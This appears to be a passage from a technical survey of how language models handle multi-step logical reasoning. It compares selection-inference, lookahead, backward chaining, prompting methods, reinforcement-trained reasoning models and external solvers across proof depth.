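Creswell and colleagues tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Gopher family and five examples per prompt. On ProofWriter, it did significantly better than direct answering and chain-of-thought at depths 0 and 1, but its lead shrank as depth increased. They attributed the shrinking lead partly to poor selection, which they also considered the main point of failure after reading the model's output.

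The number of rounds may have contributed, because the program ran for exactly as many rounds as the problem had steps, and a single useless selection left too few to finish the proof. Extra rounds raised accuracy, but less at depth 2 than at depth 1, because the model kept making similar selections.

Fine-tuning made the difference between selection and inference clearer. After brief training on ProofWriter, the model drew the right conclusion from the right premises more than 99% of the time. It selected the right premises more than 80% of the time at most depths, but did worse on deeper problems. At 99% accuracy, five inferences in a row would all be right 95% of the time, while five selections at 80% would all be right 33% of the time. The 33% figure is too low, because the researchers counted a selection as right only if it matched the reference proof exactly, and another order of steps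 may work too.

### Looking ahead before choosing

A model can choose premises better if it first checks where each choice leads. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explicit Planning Helps Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, added this check to a system much like Selection-Inference. For every candidate selection, the system imagines the next few deductions, and a separate model, the verifier, estimates how likely each imagined conclusion is to prove the goal. The score of a selection is

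ln(probability of the selection) + *α* × ln(highest verifier estimate),

where *α* sets how much the lookahead counts. If the system selects the staff rule and imagines three more deductions, it reaches the badge, the laboratory and the goggles. If it selects the mentor rule, it cannot reach the goggles within the same number of steps. With only two further deductions, neither choice would reach the goal, and the verifier would have to guess whether laboratory access or a weekly report is closer to wearing goggles.

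Zhao and colleagues tested this on PrOntoQA with GPT-3.5, using 100 problems at each depth. GPT-3.5's probabilities were not available, so the system based its choices on the lookahead alone.

| Hops | Chain-of-thought | Selection-Inference | Lookahead | Lookahead, retrained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 92% | 92% | 91% |
| 3 | 72% | 65% | 81% | 81% |
| 5 | 66% | 53% | 70% | 73% |

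Selection-Inference did well at one hop but fell close to the 50% chance baseline by five. Adding lookahead to it made no difference at one hop but raised accuracy by 16 points at three hops and 17 to 20 at five, so accuracy declined more slowly. The better lookahead system led chain-of-thought by 15 points at one hop but only 7 at five, and with 100 problems the sampling error is about 9 points either way.

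Zhao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5's deductions were almost always correct when it had selected the right premises, so most of its errors came from selecting the wrong ones. This made it a suitable model for lookahead, but lookahead removed only some of these errors because GPT-3.5 also had to choose the steps in each simulated continuation.

Lookahead can also lead the system to accept false proofs. It searches for the path the verifier scores highest, so when no proof exists, it favors paths that the verifier wrongly scores highly. Zhao and colleagues measured this with small T5 models on Entailment Bank, a set of science arguments written in ordinary language. Averaged over every possible cutoff for accepting a proof, lookahead raised accuracy on provable goals from 42% to 86% but lowered it on unprovable ones from 78% to 54%. They then retrained the verifier to give low scores to the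 false proofs the search had found, and accuracy rose to 82% on unprovable goals and was 87% on provable ones. Lookahead also increased the time per problem from 2.8 seconds to 31.

### Working backward from the goal

The methods so far build a proof forward from the facts. Backward chaining starts from the goal and asks what would prove it. Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *LAMBADA*, use an ordinary program to run the search and a language model for four small tasks:

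1. Fact check: does a stated fact prove or disprove the goal?
2. Rule selection: which rules have a conclusion that matches the goal?
3. Goal decomposition: what does the chosen rule require?
4. Sign agreement: does the rule support the goal or its negation?

No fact states that Rosa must wear goggles, so the model looks for rules about wearing goggles and finds only rule 4. To apply it, the model must show that Rosa can enter the laboratory. Only rule 3 leads to that conclusion, and it requires her to have a badge. She has a badge if she is a staff member (rule 2), and she is a staff member if she is a trainee (rule 1), which is a given fact. The model never considers the mentor or the weekly report.

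#### When the search shrinks

Working backward helps when many rules apply to the facts but few lead to the goal. If the problem had twenty more rules about trainees, such as ones giving them lockers or parking permits, a forward solver would have twenty more possible first steps, while a backward solver would not use any of them. The difference grows with depth. If three rules apply to every fact but only one leads to each conclusion, a ten-hop proof has up to 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, forward branches, while a backward solver needs only ten rules.

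Forward solving has the advantage when many rules lead to the goal but few start from the known facts. Suppose welders, painters and everyone who handles acid must also wear goggles. The backward solver may have to check whether Rosa is any of these, and each check can lead to more rules. A forward solver starting from "trainee" would never consider these rules.

Kazemi and colleagues trace a ProofWriter problem in which this happened. Two rules could settle a question about someone called Dave, and the program tried the shorter one first. That rule required showing that Dave was nice, which in turn required showing that he was green. The program tried the same two rules to show that he was green, but the shorter one led back to "Dave is nice", creating a loop, and the longer one reached the depth limit. After both failed, the program returned to the original question and tried the longer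 rule, which worked.

Kazemi and colleagues give another reason to work backward, which applies to rules with several conditions. In their example, a problem has seven facts and five rules with two conditions each. A model that picks a rule and two facts together has 105 possible combinations, while a backward solver goes through the five rules and checks at most ten conditions. This is a good argument against having a model select all its premises at once, but a weaker one against working forward, since a forward solver can also take one rule at a time and check its conditions.

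In ProLong, only one rule leads to each conclusion, so a backward solver would never take a wrong branch. It would still have to work through about 1,820 rules to prove a typical query at depth 20.

#### Results against chain-of-thought

Kazemi and colleagues tested LAMBADA with Google's PaLM 540B, using the first 1,000 test problems from ProofWriter. On depth-5 problems that included "unknown" answers, LAMBADA got 44% more answers right than chain-of-thought and 56% more than Selection-Inference. On five-hop PrOntoQA problems, the gains were 37% and 113%. These are relative gains, so an increase in accuracy from 50% to 72% would count as 44%.

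The PrOntoQA problems suit backward chaining because few rules lead to the property in question, while a solver reasoning forward through the categories keeps encountering rules about other properties. The ProofWriter comparison slightly favored LAMBADA because the chain-of-thought prompt for depth 5 contained examples of at most three hops, whereas LAMBADA's four tasks are the same at any depth.

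When Kazemi and colleagues removed the "unknown" questions from ProofWriter, chain-of-thought was competitive, and its accuracy fell little with depth. They checked 50 of its correct answers at depth 5 by hand and found that only 28% had a correct proof. In 48%, the model had invented a fact or rule, often one that led directly to the answer. LAMBADA's proofs were mostly correct. Answers could also be guessed from the wording, since most statements containing "not" were false.

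Separating the tasks mattered more than the direction of reasoning. When PaLM wrote an ordinary chain of thought backward from the goal, its answers were about as accurate as with a forward chain, but far fewer of its proofs were correct. LAMBADA needed 3.8 times fewer model calls than Selection-Inference at depth 1 and 11.8 times fewer at depth 5, but still many more than chain-of-thought.

When PaLM 540B was tested on 100 examples of each of the four tasks, choosing was again the weak point. The model was nearly perfect at checking signs, and at checking facts if it could look at two of them. It was least accurate at finding every rule that matched a goal. If the model misses the only useful rule, the program concludes that the answer is unknown, so a backward solver can show the same bias as the models that answered "unprovable" on ProLong.

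### A 2026 test on theorem proving

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Insight for Informal Theorem Proving*, compared plan-and-solve and least-to-most prompting on 313 competition problems. They fine-tuned two small 2024 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, on theorems with full proofs, then had them write proofs in ordinary mathematical language. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini scored each proof for validity, completeness and clarity.

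| Average score out of 100 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on proofs only | 23.4 | 22.6 |
| The same model with plan-and-solve | 30.7 | 23.9 |
| The same model with least-to-most | 29.6 | 24.9 |
| Fine-tuning on plans as well | 27.1 | 24.7 |
| Plans and reinforcement learning | 36.0 | 30.9 |

Both prompts raised Qwen's score by six or seven points and Llama's by one or two, and neither prompt was better on both models. The scores also reward completeness and clarity, so a proof with a clear plan may score higher even if its steps are no more valid. Wang and colleagues do not separate the results by proof length, so the gains could come mainly from short proofs.

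The last two rows come from tests of whether a model can learn to plan. Wang and colleagues argue that models fail mainly because they do not recognize a proof's key ideas, such as which theorem to use or what object to construct. They reason, as in the geometric law, that if a proof needs *k* key ideas and the model finds each with a probability below *δ*, it completes the proof with a probability below *δ*<sup>*k*</sup>. With four key ideas and a 50% chance of finding each, the chance of finding all four is about 6%. Wang and colleagues therefore trained models to write the key ideas first, then a sketch, and then the proof.

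They conclude that this training works better than asking for a plan in the prompt, but the table supports that only for the version with reinforcement learning. Without it, the Qwen model trained on plans scored below both prompting methods, and the Llama model scored about the same as them. DeepSeek-R1 graded proofs during the reinforcement learning and was also one of the two judges in the test, so part of the final gain may come from learning to suit that judge's grading.

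## The prompting methods compared

The gains reported so far for each method come from different models and problems, so they can't be compared directly. A fair comparison tests several methods on the same problems with the same model, and the problems must vary in difficulty to show how accuracy falls. *Logical Phase Transitions* does this for direct answering, chain-of-thought, tree-of-thought and two methods with more elaborate prompts. However, it grades problems by a complexity score instead of proof depth, and it does not test self-consistency.

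### A complexity score instead of depth

The score starts from a version of the problem in formal logic. It multiplies the number of times each logical operator appears by a weight, adds twice the number of hops *h*, and takes the square root:

complexity = √(sum of weight × count + 2*h*).

"And" and "or" have a weight of 1. "Not", "every" and "some" have a weight of 2, "if … then" has 3, and "either … or, but not both" has 3.5. There is no separate term for the number of premises, but an extra premise usually adds operators.

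Each rule in the goggles problem contains one "every" and one "if … then", which together add 5. Seven rules and four hops give a score of √(35 + 8), or about 6.6. Without the three distractor rules, the score would be √(20 + 8), or about 5.3, although the proof would be the same.

A high score can mean a deep proof, a long list of rules or complicated rules. The researchers chose the weights that made the score correlate most strongly with accuracy. The correlation was −0.391 for the full weighted sum, −0.370 for hops alone and −0.385 with hops left out. Since hops alone and the other terms without hops each predict accuracy almost as well as the full sum, the score cannot be used to tell how much of a decline in accuracy comes from depth.

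### How abrupt the drops are

The researchers sorted problems into nine bins of increasing complexity and tested 16 models. They concluded that accuracy stays stable and then collapses at critical levels of complexity. Each question has three possible answers (true, false or uncertain), so guessing scores 33%.

| Bin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 85% | 75% | 60% | 54% | 37% | 39% | 37% | 33% |
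| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 95% | 82% | 84% | 79% | 70% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95% | 91% | 87% | 83% | 70% | 70% | 59% | 54% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95% | 86% | 87% | 78% | 72% | 60% | 48% | 47% | 47% |

Qwen3-14B fits that description best, as its accuracy falls from 70% to 32% over two bins. Qwen2.5-7B has no stable stretch before its decline. GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.1 never lose more than 13 points between neighboring bins, and both remain above chance in the last bin.

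The square root also makes declines at high complexity look steeper, because each additional point on the scale covers more operators and hops than the last. Moving from a score of 2 to 3 adds 5 to the sum under the root, while moving from 8 to 9 adds 17.

### Five methods at three levels of complexity

To compare the methods, the researchers grouped the problems into three bands. Besides the methods already described, they tested SymbCoT and DetermLR. In SymbCoT, the model translates the problem into logical notation before reasoning. DetermLR (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is a way of planning which premises to use. The model separates plain facts about the subject of the question from all other premises and combines the most relevant ones. It keeps a new conclusion only if it judges the conclusion valid, useful and not a repeat.

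The table gives accuracy, with the score after correction for guessing in brackets.

| Method | Low complexity | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 60.6% (41%) | 49.8% (25%) | 38.6% (8%) |
| Chain-of-thought | 75.5% (63%) | 58.4% (38%) | 39.4% (9%) |
| Tree-of-thought | 82.0% (73%) | 64.8% (47%) | 42.4% (14%) |
| DetermLR | 84.0% (76%) | 63.9% (46%) | 43.8% (16%) |
| SymbCoT | 83.8% (76%) | 63.7% (46%) | 46.9% (20%) |

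The methods' scores differ most on easy problems and all approach the accuracy of guessing on hard ones. As the problems get harder, the gap between the best and worst scores shrinks from 23 points to 15 and then 8. Chain-of-thought leads direct answering by 15 points on the easiest problems and by less than one point on the hardest.

The researchers do not name the model used in the comparison, but the overall scores match those they report for Qwen2.5-7B, which they ran in a compressed 4-bit version. The number of problems is less clear, because the test set has 1,500 but scores such as 49.55% and 50.91% for direct answering are impossible with that many and fit a test of 220. With 220 problems, each band would have about 73 and a sampling error of about 11 points either way, which is larger than any difference between methods in the high band.

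Fine-tuning this model on problems graded by complexity helped about as much as prompting did. With ordinary chain-of-thought, the fine-tuned model scored 84.0%, 64.2% and 46.8%, which in every band is within a percentage point of the original model's score with the best prompting method.

#### How far a small model's result carries

A stronger model would do much better on the same problems, so the methods would converge at higher complexity. In the fifth bin, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54% and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 72%. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5.5 answered 88.8% of questions correctly on another three-answer logic test. That test classifies problems by their total number of inferences, and only 2.1% of its seven-inference problems contain a seven-step chain, so the score is not evidence about deep proofs either.

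It is less clear whether better prompting helps stronger models as much as weaker ones. In Sun and colleagues' tests on ProofWriter, tree-of-thought scored 9 points higher than chain-of-thought with GPT-3.5 but only 3 points higher with GPT-4. In He and Roy's tests, it scored 19 points higher with GPT-4o mini and 18 points higher with GPT-4o. Neither study tested the prompting methods on a reasoning model.

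### Raising the level or slowing the decay

After correction for guessing, accuracy on a proof of *N* steps can be modeled as *A* × *p*<sup>*N*</sup>, where *p* is the accuracy of each step and *A* accounts for failures unrelated to length, such as misreading the question. A method that raises *A* improves accuracy by the same proportion at every length, while one that raises *p* makes accuracy fall more slowly as proofs get longer.

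Dividing one method's accuracy by the other's at each depth separates these effects. If *A* rises from 0.6 to 0.8, accuracy is 1.33 times higher at every depth. If *p* rises from 0.95 to 0.97, accuracy is 1.11 times higher after 5 steps, 1.52 times after 20 and 2.8 times after 50. The ratio should therefore grow with depth when a method slows the decay.

Dividing the corrected scores from *Logical Phase Transitions* by those for direct answering gives these ratios:

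| Method | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Tree-of-thought | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| DetermLR | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| SymbCoT | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

For the first three methods, the ratio stays level or falls, so they seem to raise accuracy overall without slowing its decline with proof depth. SymbCoT's ratio rises on the hardest problems, but all the ratios for those problems are uncertain because their denominator is a corrected score of only 8%.

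The researchers reach a similar conclusion by plotting separate accuracy curves for direct answering and chain-of-thought. Chain-of-thought raised accuracy at nearly every level of complexity, but accuracy began to fall steeply at about the same level with both methods. They say that prompting does not extend the "complexity horizon".

That is true of where the drop begins, but not of the horizon if it is defined as the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level. Raising *A* from 0.6 to 0.8 with *p* at 0.95 adds 5.6 steps to this horizon, whatever level is chosen. The gain therefore matters a good deal for short proofs but very little for long ones. The table of scores shows a shift of this kind, with chain-of-thought doing about as well on medium problems (38%) as direct answering does on easy ones (41%).

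Two earlier experiments with planning-based prompting give different answers. Least-to-most prompting slowed the decay on the last-letter task, mainly by making each step smaller.

In Zhao and colleagues' test on PrOntoQA, the lookahead system with the retrained verifier kept 56% of its one-hop score at five hops, and chain-of-thought kept 62%, both after correction for guessing. Lookahead scored higher at one hop, but its score did not clearly fall more slowly with depth.

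### Comparisons that include self-consistency

No one appears to have compared chain-of-thought, self-consistency, tree-of-thought and planning-based prompting on the same model at each proof depth. Sun and colleagues came closest, testing all four on 600 questions from ProofWriter's depth-5 set, but they reported only one overall score for each method.

A later study by He and Roy, which did chart accuracy by depth, used 600 questions from the same set but left out self-consistency. Both studies include Cumulative Reasoning, a method from Zhang, Yang and colleagues' *Cumulative Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023). It uses one prompt to propose a conclusion, another to check it and a third to decide when the question is settled. Later steps can use any accepted conclusion.

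| Method | Sun and colleagues: GPT-4, right answers | Steps | He and Roy: GPT-4o, right proofs | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 46.8% | 1 | – | – |
| Chain-of-thought | 67.4% | 1 | 73.5% | 4.3 |
| Self-consistency | 69.3% | 16 | – | – |
| Selection-Inference | 70.7% | 17.5 | 68.0% | 19.4 |
| LAMBADA | 72.0% | 15.0 | 86.7% | 19.6 |
| Tree-of-thought | 70.3% | 24.6 | 91.0% | 20.2 |
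| Cumulative Reasoning | 71.7% | 16.8 | 75.3% | 25.7 |
| The study's own method | 79.2% | 14.6 | 97.0% | 23.5 |

In the first study, writing out steps raised accuracy by 21 points over direct answering, by far the largest gain. The next five methods scored within three points of one another, less than the sampling error of about four points either way. Only DetermLR scored clearly higher than them.

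In the second study, tree-of-thought and LAMBADA outperform chain-of-thought by much more than in the first, while Selection-Inference does worse than chain-of-thought. The studies use different models, and the second uses a stricter standard, counting valid proofs instead of right answers. The researchers also wrote their own versions of the rival methods, so a method's rank can depend on who implements it. In both studies, the researchers' own method ranked first.

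He and Roy attribute the weak results of Selection-Inference and Cumulative Reasoning to wasted steps. Neither method requires each step to build on the latest conclusion, so both often choose unproductive premises, and Selection-Inference often derives the same fact again. They stopped Selection-Inference after ten rounds because it rarely produced anything new after that.

Voting had a small effect in other logic tests too. Zhang and colleagues found that self-consistency with 16 chains per question changed accuracy by −2 to +5 points compared with a single chain. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by people, *FOLIO* (2022) reports 68.9% for chain-of-thought, 69.5% for self-consistency and 70.0% for tree-of-thought. Sun and colleagues report 67.7%, 68.1% and 69.1% for the same three methods on a different part of the dataset.

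Zhang and colleagues also rank the methods theoretically, with self-consistency doing no better than tree-of-thought, and tree-of-thought no better than Cumulative Reasoning. As with the formal checker described earlier, choosing a correct step at each stage succeeds more often than relying on one of several complete attempts to be correct. The proof assumes that the checker is nearly perfect and that a larger store of accepted conclusions never makes the next step less likely to be correct. The advantage can be much smaller when the model checks its own steps, as the one-point gap between self-consistency and tree-of-thought in Sun and colleagues' ProofWriter test suggests.

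Checking accounted for most of the gain from Cumulative Reasoning. On a subset of FOLIO, GPT-3.5 scored 73.0% with the full method and 64.2% without the checking prompt, about the same as with ordinary chain-of-thought (64.6%).

### Accuracy at equal cost

None of these comparisons gives every method the same amount of computation. In He and Roy's comparison, chain-of-thought uses one response averaging 4.3 written steps, while tree-of-thought uses about 20 model calls. More sampling would probably not close the 18-point gap between the two methods, since sampling 16 chains added only two points to GPT-4's score in Sun and colleagues' test.

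The step counts are also a poor measure of how much computation each method uses, because Sun and colleagues count a single operation in a tree search as one step, the same as a whole chain of thought. They report no token counts, but their average times per problem are 143 seconds for tree-of-thought, 100 for Cumulative Reasoning and 62 for DetermLR.

Whether sampling or search is cheaper can depend on the provider's token prices. Suppose a problem takes 500 tokens to state. Sampling 16 chains of 200 tokens from one prompt uses 3,700 tokens if the provider counts the prompt once. A search with 25 calls, each with the problem as input and 30 tokens of output, uses 13,250, or 3.6 times as many. If output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, the search is only about 17% more expensive.

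*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared prompting methods at equal computing budgets on five sets of mathematics, common-sense and multi-document questions. With GPT-3.5, self-consistency beat plan-and-solve and least-to-most prompting in most cases. The exception was HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. Plan-and-solve did better there when it also sampled several solutions and took a vote. Wang and colleagues conclude that the published gains of these methods came mainly from extra computation.

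Tree-of-thought was more competitive, but only with a strong model. On the Game of 24, GPT-4 solved far more puzzles with tree-of-thought than with self-consistency, even with the same inference budget, because self-consistency stopped improving early. With GPT-3.5, tree-of-thought did considerably worse than self-consistency. These tasks are not deep proofs, so the results do not show which method would be best with equal budgets as depth increases.

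Methods that use a separate call for every inference need far more tokens on deep problems, because both the number of calls and the length of each prompt grow with depth. On a typical ProLong problem, making one call per rule, with the whole program in each prompt, would take about 240,000 tokens per question at depth 10 and about 83 million at depth 20. The system could reduce this by storing the processed text or giving each call only the rules it needs.

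## Reasoning models and external solvers

Tree search and planning methods spread a proof over many model calls, with separate prompts to propose, check and choose steps. A reasoning model can do all of this in one long chain of thought. On the goggles problem, it might write: "Rosa has a mentor, so she files a weekly report. No rule applies to that. But Rosa is also a staff member, so she has a badge." The model follows one line of inference until no rule applies, then goes back to the start and tries another, without a program to manage the branches.

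### How reinforcement learning produces long chains

Wang and colleagues studied this training with ScaleLogic, their name for the generator described earlier that hides one sound proof among several broken ones. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with its thinking mode turned off. The model attempts each problem eight times. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and in the required format, and 0 otherwise. The training program then compares the attempts with one another:

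advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of the eight attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.58. The program makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

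The reward does not depend directly on checking or backtracking, but both become more common if chains that contain them reach the right answer more often. On problems up to depth 8, the average response grew from about 1,700 tokens to 5,600, and accuracy rose from 34% to 90% (random guessing would score 25%). When the researchers gave random rewards, or rewarded only the format, responses became shorter and accuracy hardly changed.

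The trained model also did better on ordinary mathematics. One problem was to count the values of a number that give an equation exactly one solution. The original model checked one case and was wrong in all eight attempts, while the trained model was right in seven. In the published attempt, the trained model wrote "Wait — but maybe there's more to it" and found a second case.

Another copy of the model, trained to imitate correct proofs, scored 97% on the logic problems. However, its average on eight mathematics and science tests fell from 49% to 24%, while reinforcement learning raised that average to 56%. The imitation-trained copy's correct responses contained an average of 6.6 checkable statements, compared with 50.5 for the model trained by reinforcement learning.

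A theorem prover confirmed 94.6% of those 50.5 statements, so a correct response contained almost three unsupported statements on average. Still, 89% of the correct answers followed from statements earlier in the response, so most were not lucky guesses.

### The equivalence-class test

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, compared models with and without this kind of training on a very simple task. The prompt lists random equalities between up to 144 variables, such as *a*<sub>1</sub> = *a*<sub>7</sub>, and the model must determine whether two of the variables are equal. Depth is the smallest number of equalities needed to link the two.

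With thinking off, DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong on about 4% of questions at depth 1, 58% at depth 2 and 85% at depth 3. Guessing would give 50% errors, so the depth 3 result is worse than chance, although Zheng and colleagues call it near-random. Two variables have a depth only if a chain links them, so the right answer is always "yes", and at depth 3 the model mostly answered "no". The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer, so the model probably wrote few or no steps. The result is therefore better evidence of how such a model answers directly than of how well it reasons when it writes out its steps.

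The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was wrong on 0.04% of questions at depth 3 and 0.78% at depth 7. If accuracy per step were the same at both depths, the error rate would slightly more than double, but it rose about twentyfold. The exact growth is uncertain, because 0.04% is one mistake in 2,500 questions.

The two models' errors also peaked at different numbers of equalities. R1 made the most errors with roughly 70 equalities among 144 variables, when the linking chains are longest. V3.2 did worst with about 360, when nearly all the variables are equal and a tendency to answer "no" is most often wrong.

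At the worst density for each model, V3.2 was wrong more than 90% of the time with thinking off and about 1% with thinking on. GPT-5 mini's error rate also peaked at about 1%. R1's reached 3.4%, and rose above 10% with 200 variables.

With thinking off, V3.2 barely improved when the prompt stated the rules of equality or included worked examples. It improved more when the prompt described the variables as points in a network. Sampling five answers per question reduced errors but left many, even though the usual scoring counts a question as solved if any of the five is right. Coin flips would solve 97% of questions under that scoring, so V3.2's errors were systematic.

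### What it costs to learn greater depth

Wang and colleagues trained separate models for different depths and counted the training steps that each needed to reach 90% accuracy. The number of steps *T* grew as a power of the depth *D*:

*T* ∝ *D*<sup>*γ*</sup>.

The exponent *γ* depends on how expressive the logic is, meaning what kinds of rules the problems contain.

| Rules in the problems | *γ* | Cost of doubling the depth |
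|---|---|---|
| Only "if … then" | 1.05 | 2.1 times |
| "And" as well | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
| "Not" as well | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| "Or" and "everyone" as well | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

When the logic has only "if … then", each extra hop takes about the same amount of training to learn. Adding "and" increases the training needed for greater depth, partly because the number of proof steps then grows faster than the depth. In the richest logic, the model needed 98 training steps for depth 8 and 414, or about 850,000 attempted solutions, for depth 14. Computation grew faster than these counts, because responses also became longer.

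*γ* also depends on the choice of training problems. In the logic with "and", it was 1.33 when the problems gradually became deeper, 1.70 when they covered all depths from the start, and 2.36 when every problem had the maximum depth. A likely reason is that a weak model often fails all eight attempts at a deep problem and so learns nothing from it.

Training lets models solve deeper proofs, but only up to a limit. In the most expressive logic, the accuracy of models trained on the deepest problems fell to chance at about three times their training depth.

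Wang and colleagues also tested six existing models on this logic at even depths from 4 to 32. GPT-4o's accuracy was near chance by depth 8 and DeepSeek-V3.1's by depth 20. The four reasoning models (GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B) stayed above chance at greater depths, but their accuracy fell markedly beyond depth 12. Qwen3.5 was still above chance at depth 32. With 30 problems per depth, the sampling error is up to 18 points either way. At depth 28, the 4-billion-parameter model with ScaleLogic training scored 40%, which only Qwen3.5 matched. The small model had practised on this type of problem and the others had not, so its score shows the value of targeted training rather than greater general ability.

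### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known claim that reasoning models fail once problems become hard enough comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The Apple researchers tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles of increasing size: the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, block stacking and River Crossing. In River Crossing, actor-agent pairs share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present.

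Reasoning before answering helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Around that point the models also began to produce less reasoning, although most responses were far below the 64,000-token limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

The shape of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi is weak evidence for this, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that gets every move right 99.5% of the time would solve 86% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with eight and 0.6% with ten. But a constant error rate does not fully explain the collapse, since Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks and after move 100 with 10.

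#### Output limits

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that listing thousands of moves tests output length more than reasoning. A 15-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 32,767 moves. When the prompt asked for a short program that prints the solution, several models answered with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that they know the algorithm, a standard programming exercise, but it doesn't show that they can carry it out themselves.

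The limit also does not explain well where models fail. If a move takes ten tokens to write, a solution takes about 10,000 tokens with ten disks and 41,000 with twelve. Models were already failing at eight disks, which take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. A model would reach the limit with fewer disks if it also listed the moves several times while thinking.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each new prompt continuing from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so output length was not the only obstacle. Rameshkumar and colleagues' tests on DeepRD also suggest this, since models rarely reached their token limits.

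#### Unsolvable puzzles

The objection to River Crossing is stronger. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat that holds three for all the larger puzzles, but six or more pairs cannot cross in it, so failures with six or more pairs are not evidence about the models. The objection does not cover every failure, because Claude also failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle and ran each ten times. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which can take 200 moves. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to difficulty when puzzles differ in how many solutions they have.

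Accuracy still falls with proof depth in tests that control for other features. Juran and colleagues generated 600 logic problems, each requiring a known number of proof steps, from 1 to 20. Among problems with fewer than 15 premises, accuracy fell from 58% on those requiring up to 7 steps to 17% on those requiring 13 or more.

The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi was therefore real for these models, but it does not show a general limit on how many steps models can carry out. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum test, GPT-5 made over 2,000 additions in one response.

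### What prompting still adds

Instructions alone do little to improve a reasoning model's performance. Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, and the models failed at about the same puzzle size as they did without it. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini take turns on the Tower of Hanoi. The pair struggled with four or more disks, often moving the same disks back and forth.

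Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested two other prompts on a puzzle in which a list must be sorted by swapping neighboring items. Encouraging longer and more careful reasoning raised the scores of four reasoning models by at most one percentage point. Telling the models the exact number of swaps required raised scores by about six points, but a user would not normally know that number.

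Prompting improves accuracy much more when a program does part of the work. Meyerson and colleagues also put the algorithm in the prompt for their million-step run, but a program tracked the position and ran a vote on every move. Every move was correct.

### Handing the deduction to a solver

A program called a solver can also take over the deduction, after the model translates the problem into formal logic. For the goggles problem, the model would write formulas such as trainee(*x*) → staff(*x*) for the rules and trainee(Rosa) for the fact, and the solver would search for a proof of goggles(Rosa). The solver applies logical rules exactly and does not skip branches, so if the translation is right, a 20-hop proof is as reliable as a four-hop one.

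Depth can still matter indirectly, because a longer proof relies on more translated sentences. A chain of *N* hops uses *N* rules, one fact and the question. If the model translates each sentence correctly with probability *t*, all the translations the proof needs are correct with probability *t*<sup>*N*+2</sup>. When *t* is 0.99, this probability is 94% for four hops and 80% for 20.

These errors are easier to contain than errors in a chain of thought, because a mistake in one sentence does not normally cause mistakes in the next. But the model must use the same name for a predicate in every rule. If it writes "has_badge" in rule 2 and "holds_badge" in rule 3, the solver cannot connect the two rules.

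#### Errors the solver cannot see

*From Errors to Proofs* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of bad translation. A malformed translation breaks the rules of the formal language, for instance by leaving out a bracket. The solver returns an error, and systems such as Logic-LM (2023) send the error message back to the model so it can try again. An unfaithful translation follows those rules but changes the meaning of the original. If the model reverses rule 4 to "Everyone who must wear goggles can enter the laboratory", the solver runs without an error but cannot prove that Rosa must wear goggles.

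*HyperLogic* (2026), a Chinese reasoning benchmark, gives the same warning about its own reference answers, which come from a solver. Right answers do not prove that a translation is faithful either. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) notes that an error in translating a sentence can stay hidden if the proof does not use that sentence, as would happen with rule 7 about visitors.

*Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) reports that even advanced models make systematic mistakes when translating single sentences into logical formulas. Smaller models are also worse at using a solver's error messages. The paper proposes having the model define the predicates before writing the formulas, with a checker that catches predicates used with the wrong number of arguments.

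#### How much a solver helps

In tests on problems such as scheduling and seating plans, *From Errors to Proofs* found that a solver matched or beat chain-of-thought in most domains but failed in one because of poor translation. The solver's clearest advantage was that it could prove that a plan was the best possible or that no plan existed, although the guarantee covers only the problem as translated.

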